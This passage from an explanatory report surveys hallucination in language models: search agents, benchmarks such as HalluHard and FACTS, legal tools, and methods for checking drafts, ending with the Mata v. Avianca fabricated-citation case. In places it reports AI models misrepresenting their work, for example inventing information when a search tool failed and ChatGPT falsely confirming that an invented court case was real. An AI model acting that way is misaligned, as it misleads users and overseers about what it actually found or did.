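If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only 77% of the time. The last two errors are especially hard to notice because the reply links to a real page on the right subject, so a reader has to open the page to find the mistake.

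*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle steps for a program that checks models' claims. A language model writes a query, and a search service returns five candidate sources. The program typically downloads up to two web pages and one PDF, cuts the text into blocks, and uses vectors to pick the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words in total. If that isn't enough to judge the claim, the model writes another query, for up to five rounds. Many search services return only short snippets of each page. A snippet may leave out a condition or a table further down, so a system that reads only snippets can reach the wrong conclusion even when the page contains the right answer.

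### Search agents

In the simplest retrieval systems, the software around the model (the scaffold) runs one search for every question. A search agent is a model that decides whether to search, what to look for and when to stop. When it writes a search request, the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then searches again or answers.

This helps with questions that no single page answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests by Google, includes a question asking for the earliest film written by the creator of the television series *The Sopranos*. An agent can look up the creator, then the films he wrote, then their release dates, and arrive at *Grave of the Vampire*. A mistake about the creator would make the later searches useless, however well the agent carried them out.

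### Effects on short answers

Search removes most errors on simple factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 without search answered 49% correctly. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

OpenAI found a similar effect in biographies, using the FActScore test. The share of false claims from gpt-5-thinking was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it, according to OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The highest rate for any model was 37.7% without browsing and 5.7% with it, although the chart with browsing covers fewer models.

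The FACTS questions are harder. The leaderboard has 2,104 questions that models answer from memory and another 1,884 for which they can search the web. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so differences in score come from how well the models use it. The next table gives results for five models. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and abstentions.

| Model | Memory: correct | Memory: wrong | Search: correct | Search: wrong | Search: abstained | Searches per question |
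|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% | 3.6 |

When a model can search, its stored knowledge matters much less. GPT-5 mini answered 16% of the memory questions correctly, a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when both could search. Across all 15 models, scores ranged from 16% to 76% on the memory questions and from 60% to 84% on the search questions.

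The two sets contain different questions, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure the benefit of search. Cheng and colleagues report one direct comparison, on an early version of a subset whose questions require two linked facts. Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it, a much smaller gain than on SimpleQA. The developers also used Gemini models to filter the questions. For instance, they dropped some that Gemini could answer with search, and this may have lowered the older Gemini models' scores.

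Search did not stop models from guessing when they failed to find the answer. Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to 73% of the search questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 30% for GPT-5 mini. More searching didn't reliably improve accuracy. Grok 4 Fast made the most searches, 4.7 per question, and got 67% right, while Gemini 3 Pro did much better with 3.4.

Another part of the leaderboard tests reading separately from searching. Models receive a document of up to 32,000 tokens and must write a long answer based only on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74%, GPT-5 scored 70%, and o3 scored 36%. Long answers can therefore go wrong even when the model has the right document.

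### Legal research tools

Lawyers need long answers with citations, and retrieval seems well suited to the task because cases and statutes are in searchable databases. Some companies advertised their retrieval-based tools as free of hallucinated citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it described the law incorrectly or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, which was less often than GPT-4 without retrieval but far more often than the advertising suggested.

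In one example, a LexisNexis tool answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. *Casey* did set that standard, but the US Supreme Court overruled the decision in 2022. A tool can retrieve a genuine document and report its contents correctly, yet give a false answer because a later document has replaced the one it retrieved. The study tested products from 2024, so its percentages may not apply to current versions.

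### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues took most of the legal questions in their benchmark, HalluHard, from that study. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The questions on research papers come from papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. A typical programming question asks for five Scala libraries that use a certain method to keep a cluster of computers in sync.

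In each conversation, the model replies to three questions. Another language model, playing the user, writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

Outside programming, the researchers sampled 100 conversations per subject and up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. The checking program described earlier then checked whether the source cited for each claim exists and has the right details, and whether its contents support the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one reply cited a real paper on SimpleQA but said the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

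Programming replies rarely cite sources, so the program checked all 600 replies for invented packages, functions and arguments. A reply counted as a hallucination if it contained even one.

The table gives the hallucination rates of the two models that the researchers tested both with and without search.

| | GPT-5.2 with reasoning: no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5: no search | With search |
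|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average rate for both models and halved it for Opus 4.5. The rate rose in only two cases, by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 on law and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on programming. Given the numbers of claims and replies, chance could easily produce increases this small. The HalluHard project's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, lists both models at about 30% with search, but the paper's table lists GPT-5.2 at 38%.

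These rates can't be compared with the AA-Omniscience rates, because they are percentages of all checked claims or, for programming, of all replies. A true claim also counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, so the very high rates without search partly reflect how hard it is to cite the right source from memory.

The results for research papers show which errors search removed. One claim can fail both checks.

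| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search cut bad references by about four-fifths for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It cut unsupported claims by 65% for Opus 4.5 but only 30% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model may then have only a paper's title and summary, and fill in the details itself.

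The choice of sources may explain much of the gap between the two models. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedic pages far more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. A general claim linked to an encyclopedia entry is easier to support than a precise one linked to a paper, so the lower rate for Opus 4.5 doesn't prove that it reads more carefully.

The checking program also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims about research papers by hand. The program agreed with their joint verdict on 97% of references but on only 88% of judgements about content, where the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Such errors could shift the rates by several points but are unlikely to account for a drop from 84% to 30%.

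Without search, larger models had lower average rates, with 85% for GPT-5-nano, 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5. Reasoning lowered GPT-5's rate to 65% but made no real difference to DeepSeek's model. On legal questions, the rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 46% without reasoning to 29% at the low setting, then rose to 34% at medium and fell to 26% at high. Replies with more reasoning also contained more claims and references, which gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

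In the subjects that required citations, rates rose in later replies, and 3–20% of the wrong references in first replies reappeared, an example of the snowballing described earlier. In programming, rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 have both had successors since the paper appeared in February 2026, so its rates may not apply to current products. The contrast with SimpleQA is more likely to last, because a search engine can find a page that gives a date, but the model has to read a paper to describe its findings accurately.

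### When the documents lack the answer

A search can also return pages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of documents sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. Large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually answered correctly when the documents were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they weren't.

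The effect was severe in Gemma, a smaller Google model, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without documents and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Documents about the right museum may make a question look answerable, much as a familiar name can suppress a model's refusal. The researchers then decided when a model should abstain by combining its own confidence with another model's estimate of whether the documents were sufficient. This made the answers it did give 2–10% more likely to be correct. The documents alone are not enough for this decision, because a model can sometimes fill a gap in them from memory.

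This problem is especially severe for news, because for a time there may be no reliable page to find. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models gave false information both before and after the charity published articles on the subject. Before publication, a chatbot could at best have said that it found no reliable report. Afterwards, a correction was available, so the failure must have occurred somewhere between the decision to search and the final answer.

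For news, the search step may be the main problem. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI tested six models with web-search tools and found that the models were weakest at finding relevant reports. In HalluHard, by contrast, the models usually cited a real source but often misreported what it contained.

Chatbots did better on established civic topics. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers and data scientists asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Subjects included voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. Official pages on these subjects existed long before the test, which may explain why chatbots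 did better on them than on new fakes.

The remaining errors mostly concerned when and where a rule applies. Some chatbots gave outdated figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it covered the whole country. Such an answer may match a real page word for word, so to avoid the error a chatbot has to check the page's date and the region it covers, as well as its subject.

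### When the search tool fails

A search can also fail completely, and the model should then tell the user. OpenAI tested this for its GPT-5 system card (2025) by disabling the browsing tool or making it return error codes. Earlier reasoning models had often invented the information they were supposed to look up when this happened. GPT-5 with reasoning did this far less often than o3, but still did it in some cases.

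OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks impossible to complete, including tasks with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The result shows that models can learn to report a failed search. It is weaker evidence about failures that produce no error message, such as a search that returns pages about the wrong museum.

### Deciding when to search

Yona and colleagues argue that a model's own uncertainty matters more when it can look facts up, because search solves the problem of storing facts but requires the system to decide when to search and how much to trust the results. If the model gives no usable signal of its confidence, the scaffold has to make these decisions by fixed rules, such as searching for every question of a certain type.

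Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions. From memory, it is right 98% of the time on 60 of them and 25% of the time on the other 40. With search, it is right 90% of the time on both groups and wrong the other 10% because it sometimes finds a bad page.

| Policy | Searches | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 69 |
| Always search | 100 | 90 |
| Search the 40 hard questions | 40 | 95 |
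| Search when unsure, with an imperfect signal | 45 | 87 |

In the third row, the assistant identifies exactly which questions are hard and gives more correct answers than if it always searched. In the last row, its confidence is too high on 10 of the hard questions and too low on 15 of the easy ones. It gives slightly fewer correct answers than if it always searched, but runs fewer than half as many searches.

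The value of a confidence signal therefore depends on its quality and on the drawbacks of searching. When searching has few drawbacks and mistakes are serious, an assistant with a weak signal should search almost every time. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which search agents overused their tools, and treat this as evidence of poor self-awareness. Some of this overuse may instead be a reasonable response to an unreliable signal, if the only drawback is a few seconds' delay.

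A model's confidence may be least reliable on the questions where search would help most. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones, such as paintings in local galleries. The models often abstained on the invented items but tended to give false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that models guess about obscure items because the training data contains some trace of them. An agent that searches only when a name is unfamiliar would therefore look up the invented painting but answer from memory about the real one.

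A model's confidence also doesn't show whether a fact has changed since training. A model may have learned last year's rate for a welfare payment from hundreds of pages and give it with high confidence. That confidence was justified when the model was trained, but the rate is now wrong. For prices, laws and holders of public office, always searching is safer than relying on any measure of the model's confidence.

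### Trusting a page or memory

After a search, the model may find that a page contradicts what it remembers. Suppose it remembers that the museum opened in 1987, and a page gives 1978. Pages of this kind are right 80% of the time, and errors in the page and in the model's memory are independent. At most one of the two years can be right. If the model's memory is right 90% of the time in such cases, the relative chances are

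- memory right, page wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- page right, memory wrong: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- both wrong: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives a 64% chance that 1987 is correct and a 29% chance that 1978 is. The model should therefore keep its answer and preferably mention the conflict. If its memory is right only 50% of the time, the chances change to 17% for 1987 and 67% for 1978, so it should follow the page.

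This calculation needs a calibrated confidence level. A model that is 90% confident but right only half the time would wrongly reject the page, and post-training often causes such overconfidence. A model that ignores its own confidence and accepts whatever it reads would also accept false pages, and the earlier experiments with planted false premises and wrong drafts suggest that this is a real risk.

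Most tests of search agents measure only whether the final answer is correct, so a high score may reflect a good search engine rather than good judgement. Yona and colleagues propose tests that also penalise an agent for looking up facts it can state correctly without searching, or for accepting a source that contradicts those facts, even if its final answer is right. Such a test would need a separate list of these facts for each model. Like calibration data, the lists would go out of date with every new version of the model.

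## Checking answers before they reach the reader

Answers written with search still contain some false claims, and answers written from memory usually contain more. A scaffold can check the draft before anyone reads it, then delete or correct the claims that fail. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a checker catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly drops 10% of the true ones. It removes 16 false claims and 8 true ones, so 4 of the remaining 76 claims are false, and the error rate falls from 20% to about 5%.

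Now suppose the checker shares half of the writer's errors, perhaps because both were trained on the same web pages, and can't detect those errors. It catches 8 of the other 10 false claims.

| | True claims left | False claims left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Independent checker | 72 | 4 | 5% |
| Checker that shares half of the errors | 72 | 12 | 14% |

Both checkers lose 8 true claims, but the second removes only half as many false ones. Making the second more skilful would help little, because even if it caught every error it could detect, 10 of the remaining 82 claims (12%) would be false. A check's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on whether it uses information the writer didn't have.

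### Comparing repeated answers

The simplest check uses only the model that wrote the answer. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) generated 20 more answers to the same prompt, with some randomness. They then asked a language model whether each new answer supported each sentence of the original, and scored each sentence by its share of "no" verdicts. Like semantic entropy, the method works because invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next, but it scores each sentence of a long answer separately.

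Researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found that 73% of the 1,908 sentences were at least partly wrong. The researchers scored each method out of 100 by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method ranks wrong sentences above correct ones. SelfCheckGPT scored 93, the best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 88, and a random ranking would score 73, the percentage of sentences that were wrong. On the harder task of finding completely false sentences in passages that were not invented throughout, SelfCheckGPT scored 53, compared with 30 for a random ranking.

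Checking one passage requires the model to generate 20 more. Each sentence is compared with all 20, and the passages averaged eight sentences, so each check takes about 160 comparisons. For rating whole passages, four extra passages worked almost as well as 20. Manakul and colleagues also tried replacing the 20 passages with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, which raised the score on the harder task from 53 to 65.

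Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, reduced the cost by testing only key facts, mainly names, dates and numbers. Their method, ConFactCheck, works as follows:

1. Tagging software picks out the key facts in the answer.
2. A small model writes a question for each one.
3. A language model answers the questions with little randomness.
4. Another model compares these answers with the original facts.
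5. If a fact matches, a statistical test checks whether the model clearly preferred its answer to the alternatives, and rejects the fact if it did not.

For example, a model might write that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked separately for the years, it gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, which exposes the error.

On one set of short questions, ConFactCheck averaged 3.8 model calls, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT, and took 9.5 seconds instead of 13.4 with Llama 3.1 8B. It was about as accurate as the best version of SelfCheckGPT, scoring higher in three of eight comparisons, tying in one and scoring lower in four, including both on long passages. Testing randomly chosen words instead of key facts worked almost as well.

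Neither method can detect an error that the model makes every time, a limit they share with semantic entropy.

### Questions answered apart from the draft

A model can also check its own draft. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had Llama 65B, an early open model, write a draft, list questions that would test the draft's facts, answer them, and then revise the draft. In their example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked where she was born, the model correctly answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

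In the simplest version, the model can see the draft while it answers the questions, so it may copy the draft's errors. In another version, each question goes into a separate prompt without the draft. A third version adds a step that compares each answer with the draft. The table shows the results for biographies.

| Version | Facts supported by Wikipedia | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
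| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Answered separately, then compared with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

The best version cut unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. These are rough counts, found by multiplying the two columns. The explicit comparison helped more than hiding the draft did.

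The loss was larger on questions that asked for lists. The most precise version reduced wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also reduced correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this a relatively small reduction, although it is more than a third of the correct names.

The method works because models are often better at single questions than at long answers. Only about 17% of the names in the draft lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. Similarly, in the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when it saw them in a new conversation. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" gave better final lists than yes-or-no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

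The answers still come from the same memory as the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without outside data, the method may confirm wrong answers. In the biography test, a search-based system from Perplexity remained more accurate on the rarest facts, where a model's memory is weakest.

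### Checking each claim against documents

Several of the experiments described earlier used biographies from FActScore, a test that checks an answer one fact at a time. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, looked for each statement in Wikipedia, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. Checking whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

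Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also had ChatGPT judge the facts, once from memory and once with relevant Wikipedia passages in its input. The table shows the share of facts that people and ChatGPT each rated as supported.

| Writer of the biographies | People | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
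| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| Perplexity, with search | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

Human reviewers found that 41.7% of the facts in biographies written by ChatGPT lacked support. When ChatGPT checked them from memory, it flagged only 9.9% of the facts, so it missed at least three-quarters of the errors. This is worse than the checker in the opening example that shared half of the writer's errors. ChatGPT underestimated the error rate even more for biographies by InstructGPT, a related OpenAI model, so bias towards its own writing does not fully explain the problem. With Wikipedia passages to check against, its estimates were much closer to the human ones.

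The reference source has gaps too. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from Perplexity that annotators had marked as unsupported. About 10% of these labels were wrong, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page. A scaffold that deletes every claim it can't find in the source will therefore delete some true ones.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extends the approach beyond Wikipedia. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it splits an answer into facts and searches Google for evidence, and the original version used GPT-3.5 as its language model. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money. Its counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported facts, which are the ones a checker has to find, correlated at only 0.82.

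FActScore and SAFE are tools for grading models, but a scaffold can apply the same steps to a draft and remove the claims that lack support. Long answers require many checks. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each, so checking one takes at least 35 judgements, plus the searches. FActScore also doesn't penalise omissions, so a scaffold tuned to maximise it could score well by cutting every biography to three well-supported facts.

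### Dropping claims until a target is met

The scaffold needs a threshold to decide from a claim's score whether to delete it. Conformal filtering uses labelled examples to set this threshold so that a chosen share of answers, such as 80%, will contain no false claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 write answers and split them into claims. In their most successful version, they scored each claim by the number of times it appeared in five alternative answers. They labelled the claims by hand, then found each answer's safe threshold, which is the lowest score cutoff that leaves only true claims.

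Suppose there are 50 labelled answers and the target is 80%. The scaffold sorts the 50 safe thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 41st. If a new question is of the same kind as the old ones, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 positions before, between or after the old ones. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st is 41/51, or 80.4%. In that case, every claim left in the new answer is true. In general, with *n* labelled answers and a permitted failure rate of *α*, the scaffold uses the threshold at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

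The guarantee holds no matter how poorly the scores separate true claims from false ones. But if they separate them poorly, the threshold will be high and the scaffold will delete more true claims.

In biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without any false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On questions from Google users, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, removing a tenth had a similar effect. Each test had only 50 questions. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it can fail much more often on some subjects than on others.

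Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, later tested the method on models that had a reference text for each question and found that the guarantee can be fragile. At strict targets the filter often deleted everything, and an empty answer counts as free of errors. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics.

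It also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled examples brought it back to the target but left far more answers empty. A developer would therefore need new labels whenever the model or the kind of question changes, as with calibration data.

Chen and colleagues also found that the checker can be small if it has the right text. DeBERTa, a model with 184 million parameters that can judge whether a claim follows from a document, matched or outperformed much larger language models at rating claims. Among the language models, larger ones were not reliably better at this task. The paper reports that DeBERTa needs over 100 times less computing than gpt-oss-20b. The factor is about 29 based on the paper's figures for a single rating, but the larger models rated each claim five times in several tests, which would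 explain the difference.

### Language models as judges

Many scaffolds use a second language model to judge the draft, in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

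Suppose a judge answers each question itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. If the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the writer gets wrong, and matches the writer's error on 60% of those, it will approve 30% of the writer's errors. If it is wrong on all of them and matches at the same rate, it will approve 60%. These percentages may not apply to free-form answers, which allow many more ways to be wrong.

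Models from the same company shared more errors, but choosing a model from another company did not guarantee different errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

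In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested how well models spot errors in scientific explanations. They took answers from AskScience, a moderated Reddit forum, and had a language model reverse a statement or replace a term in each one, for example changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". Human annotators selected 1,001 altered answers that were plausible but false. The models being tested had no reference text.

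GPT-4o first judged answers one at a time, then saw the original and altered versions side by side and had to pick the correct one. Its F1 score fell from 0.67 to 0.53, which is surprising because having the correct answer for comparison should make the task easier. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, with recall, the share of false answers that the model flags.

The drop in F1 probably overstates the difference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 67% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. If the correct answer came first in half of the pairs, the published scores imply that GPT-4o chose the same position, first or second, in almost nine out of ten pairs. Such a bias lowers F1 more than accuracy, and a scaffold can detect it by presenting each pair in both orders. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell further, from 67% to 50%, but Gemma 3 12B's rose from 65% to 71%,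 so comparison was not harder for every model.

Finding the exact error was even harder. GPT-4o located the wrong term 47% of the time when told that an answer contained one. With the term's location, it supplied the correct term 28% of the time. Prompting models to reason step by step did not help.

The newest models in ReFACT are the Gemma 3 family, from 2025, so the benchmark's scores are a poor guide to how well current models judge answers. Newer models have stored more facts and should recognise more errors. They also judge well when given evidence, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the study of impossible programming requests with notes explaining each problem.

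There is less evidence that newer judges make more independent mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, on grading against written criteria. The two types' errors remained correlated when the researchers used each vendor's higher-tier models. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of the decision models' confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unclear criteria or disagreement among the human raters, and grading is a different task from checking facts.

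Asking a judge about both a claim and its opposite can expose some mistakes without any reference text, because a judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that this fails when two models share a false belief and hold it consistently, because there is no contradiction to detect.

### Checks against an outside standard

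For some claims, a program can compare the answer with a standard that doesn't depend on any model's beliefs.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citation database | The work exists and its details match | Whether the work supports the claim |
| Running the code | The program works on the inputs tested | Whether it works on others and does what the user wanted |
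| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether it is the theorem the user meant |

The reference-checking program used by Smith and colleagues is an example of the first kind. It sometimes failed to confirm a real paper, but it never accepted an invented one in their hand-checked sample. Running code exposes many invented functions quickly, because the program stops with an error. Testing for invented packages this way is riskier, because an attacker may have registered the name. A scaffold should therefore check the name against a list of trusted packages before installing anything.

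Proof checkers are the strictest of the three. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks every step against fixed logical rules. Unless that program has a bug, it rejects any invalid step, however convincing the step looks and whichever model wrote it.

Lean can still accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants a result about all numbers between 3 and 5, but the formal version mistakenly says "greater than 5 and less than 3". No such number exists, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it even though the result is useless. Someone still has to read the theorem and its definitions, but this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

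Most claims in ordinary prose cannot be checked this exactly. A database can confirm the date of an election but not an explanation of why a party lost it. A scaffold can therefore use exact checks for references, code and calculations, and leave the rest to search and model judges.

### Fabricated court citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers skipped even the simplest of these checks and filed a brief that cited several court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. The judge fined the lawyers who filed the brief and their firm $5,000.

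The lawyer checked the case by asking the same model that had made it up. Searching a legal database for the case name or number would have shown within minutes that it was fabricated. Software could run the same search on every citation before a chatbot displays its answer, using far less computation than generating 20 extra drafts or running a panel of model judges.

The same mistake has since become common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. By the end of 2025 it listed several hundred cases from around the world. The true number is probably higher, because the database can include only cases where a court noticed the falsehoods and wrote about them.

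A lookup would not catch every legal error. The LexisNexis tool that relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* cited a real decision, so its citation would have passed. The software would also have to check whether a later ruling had overturned *Casey*.
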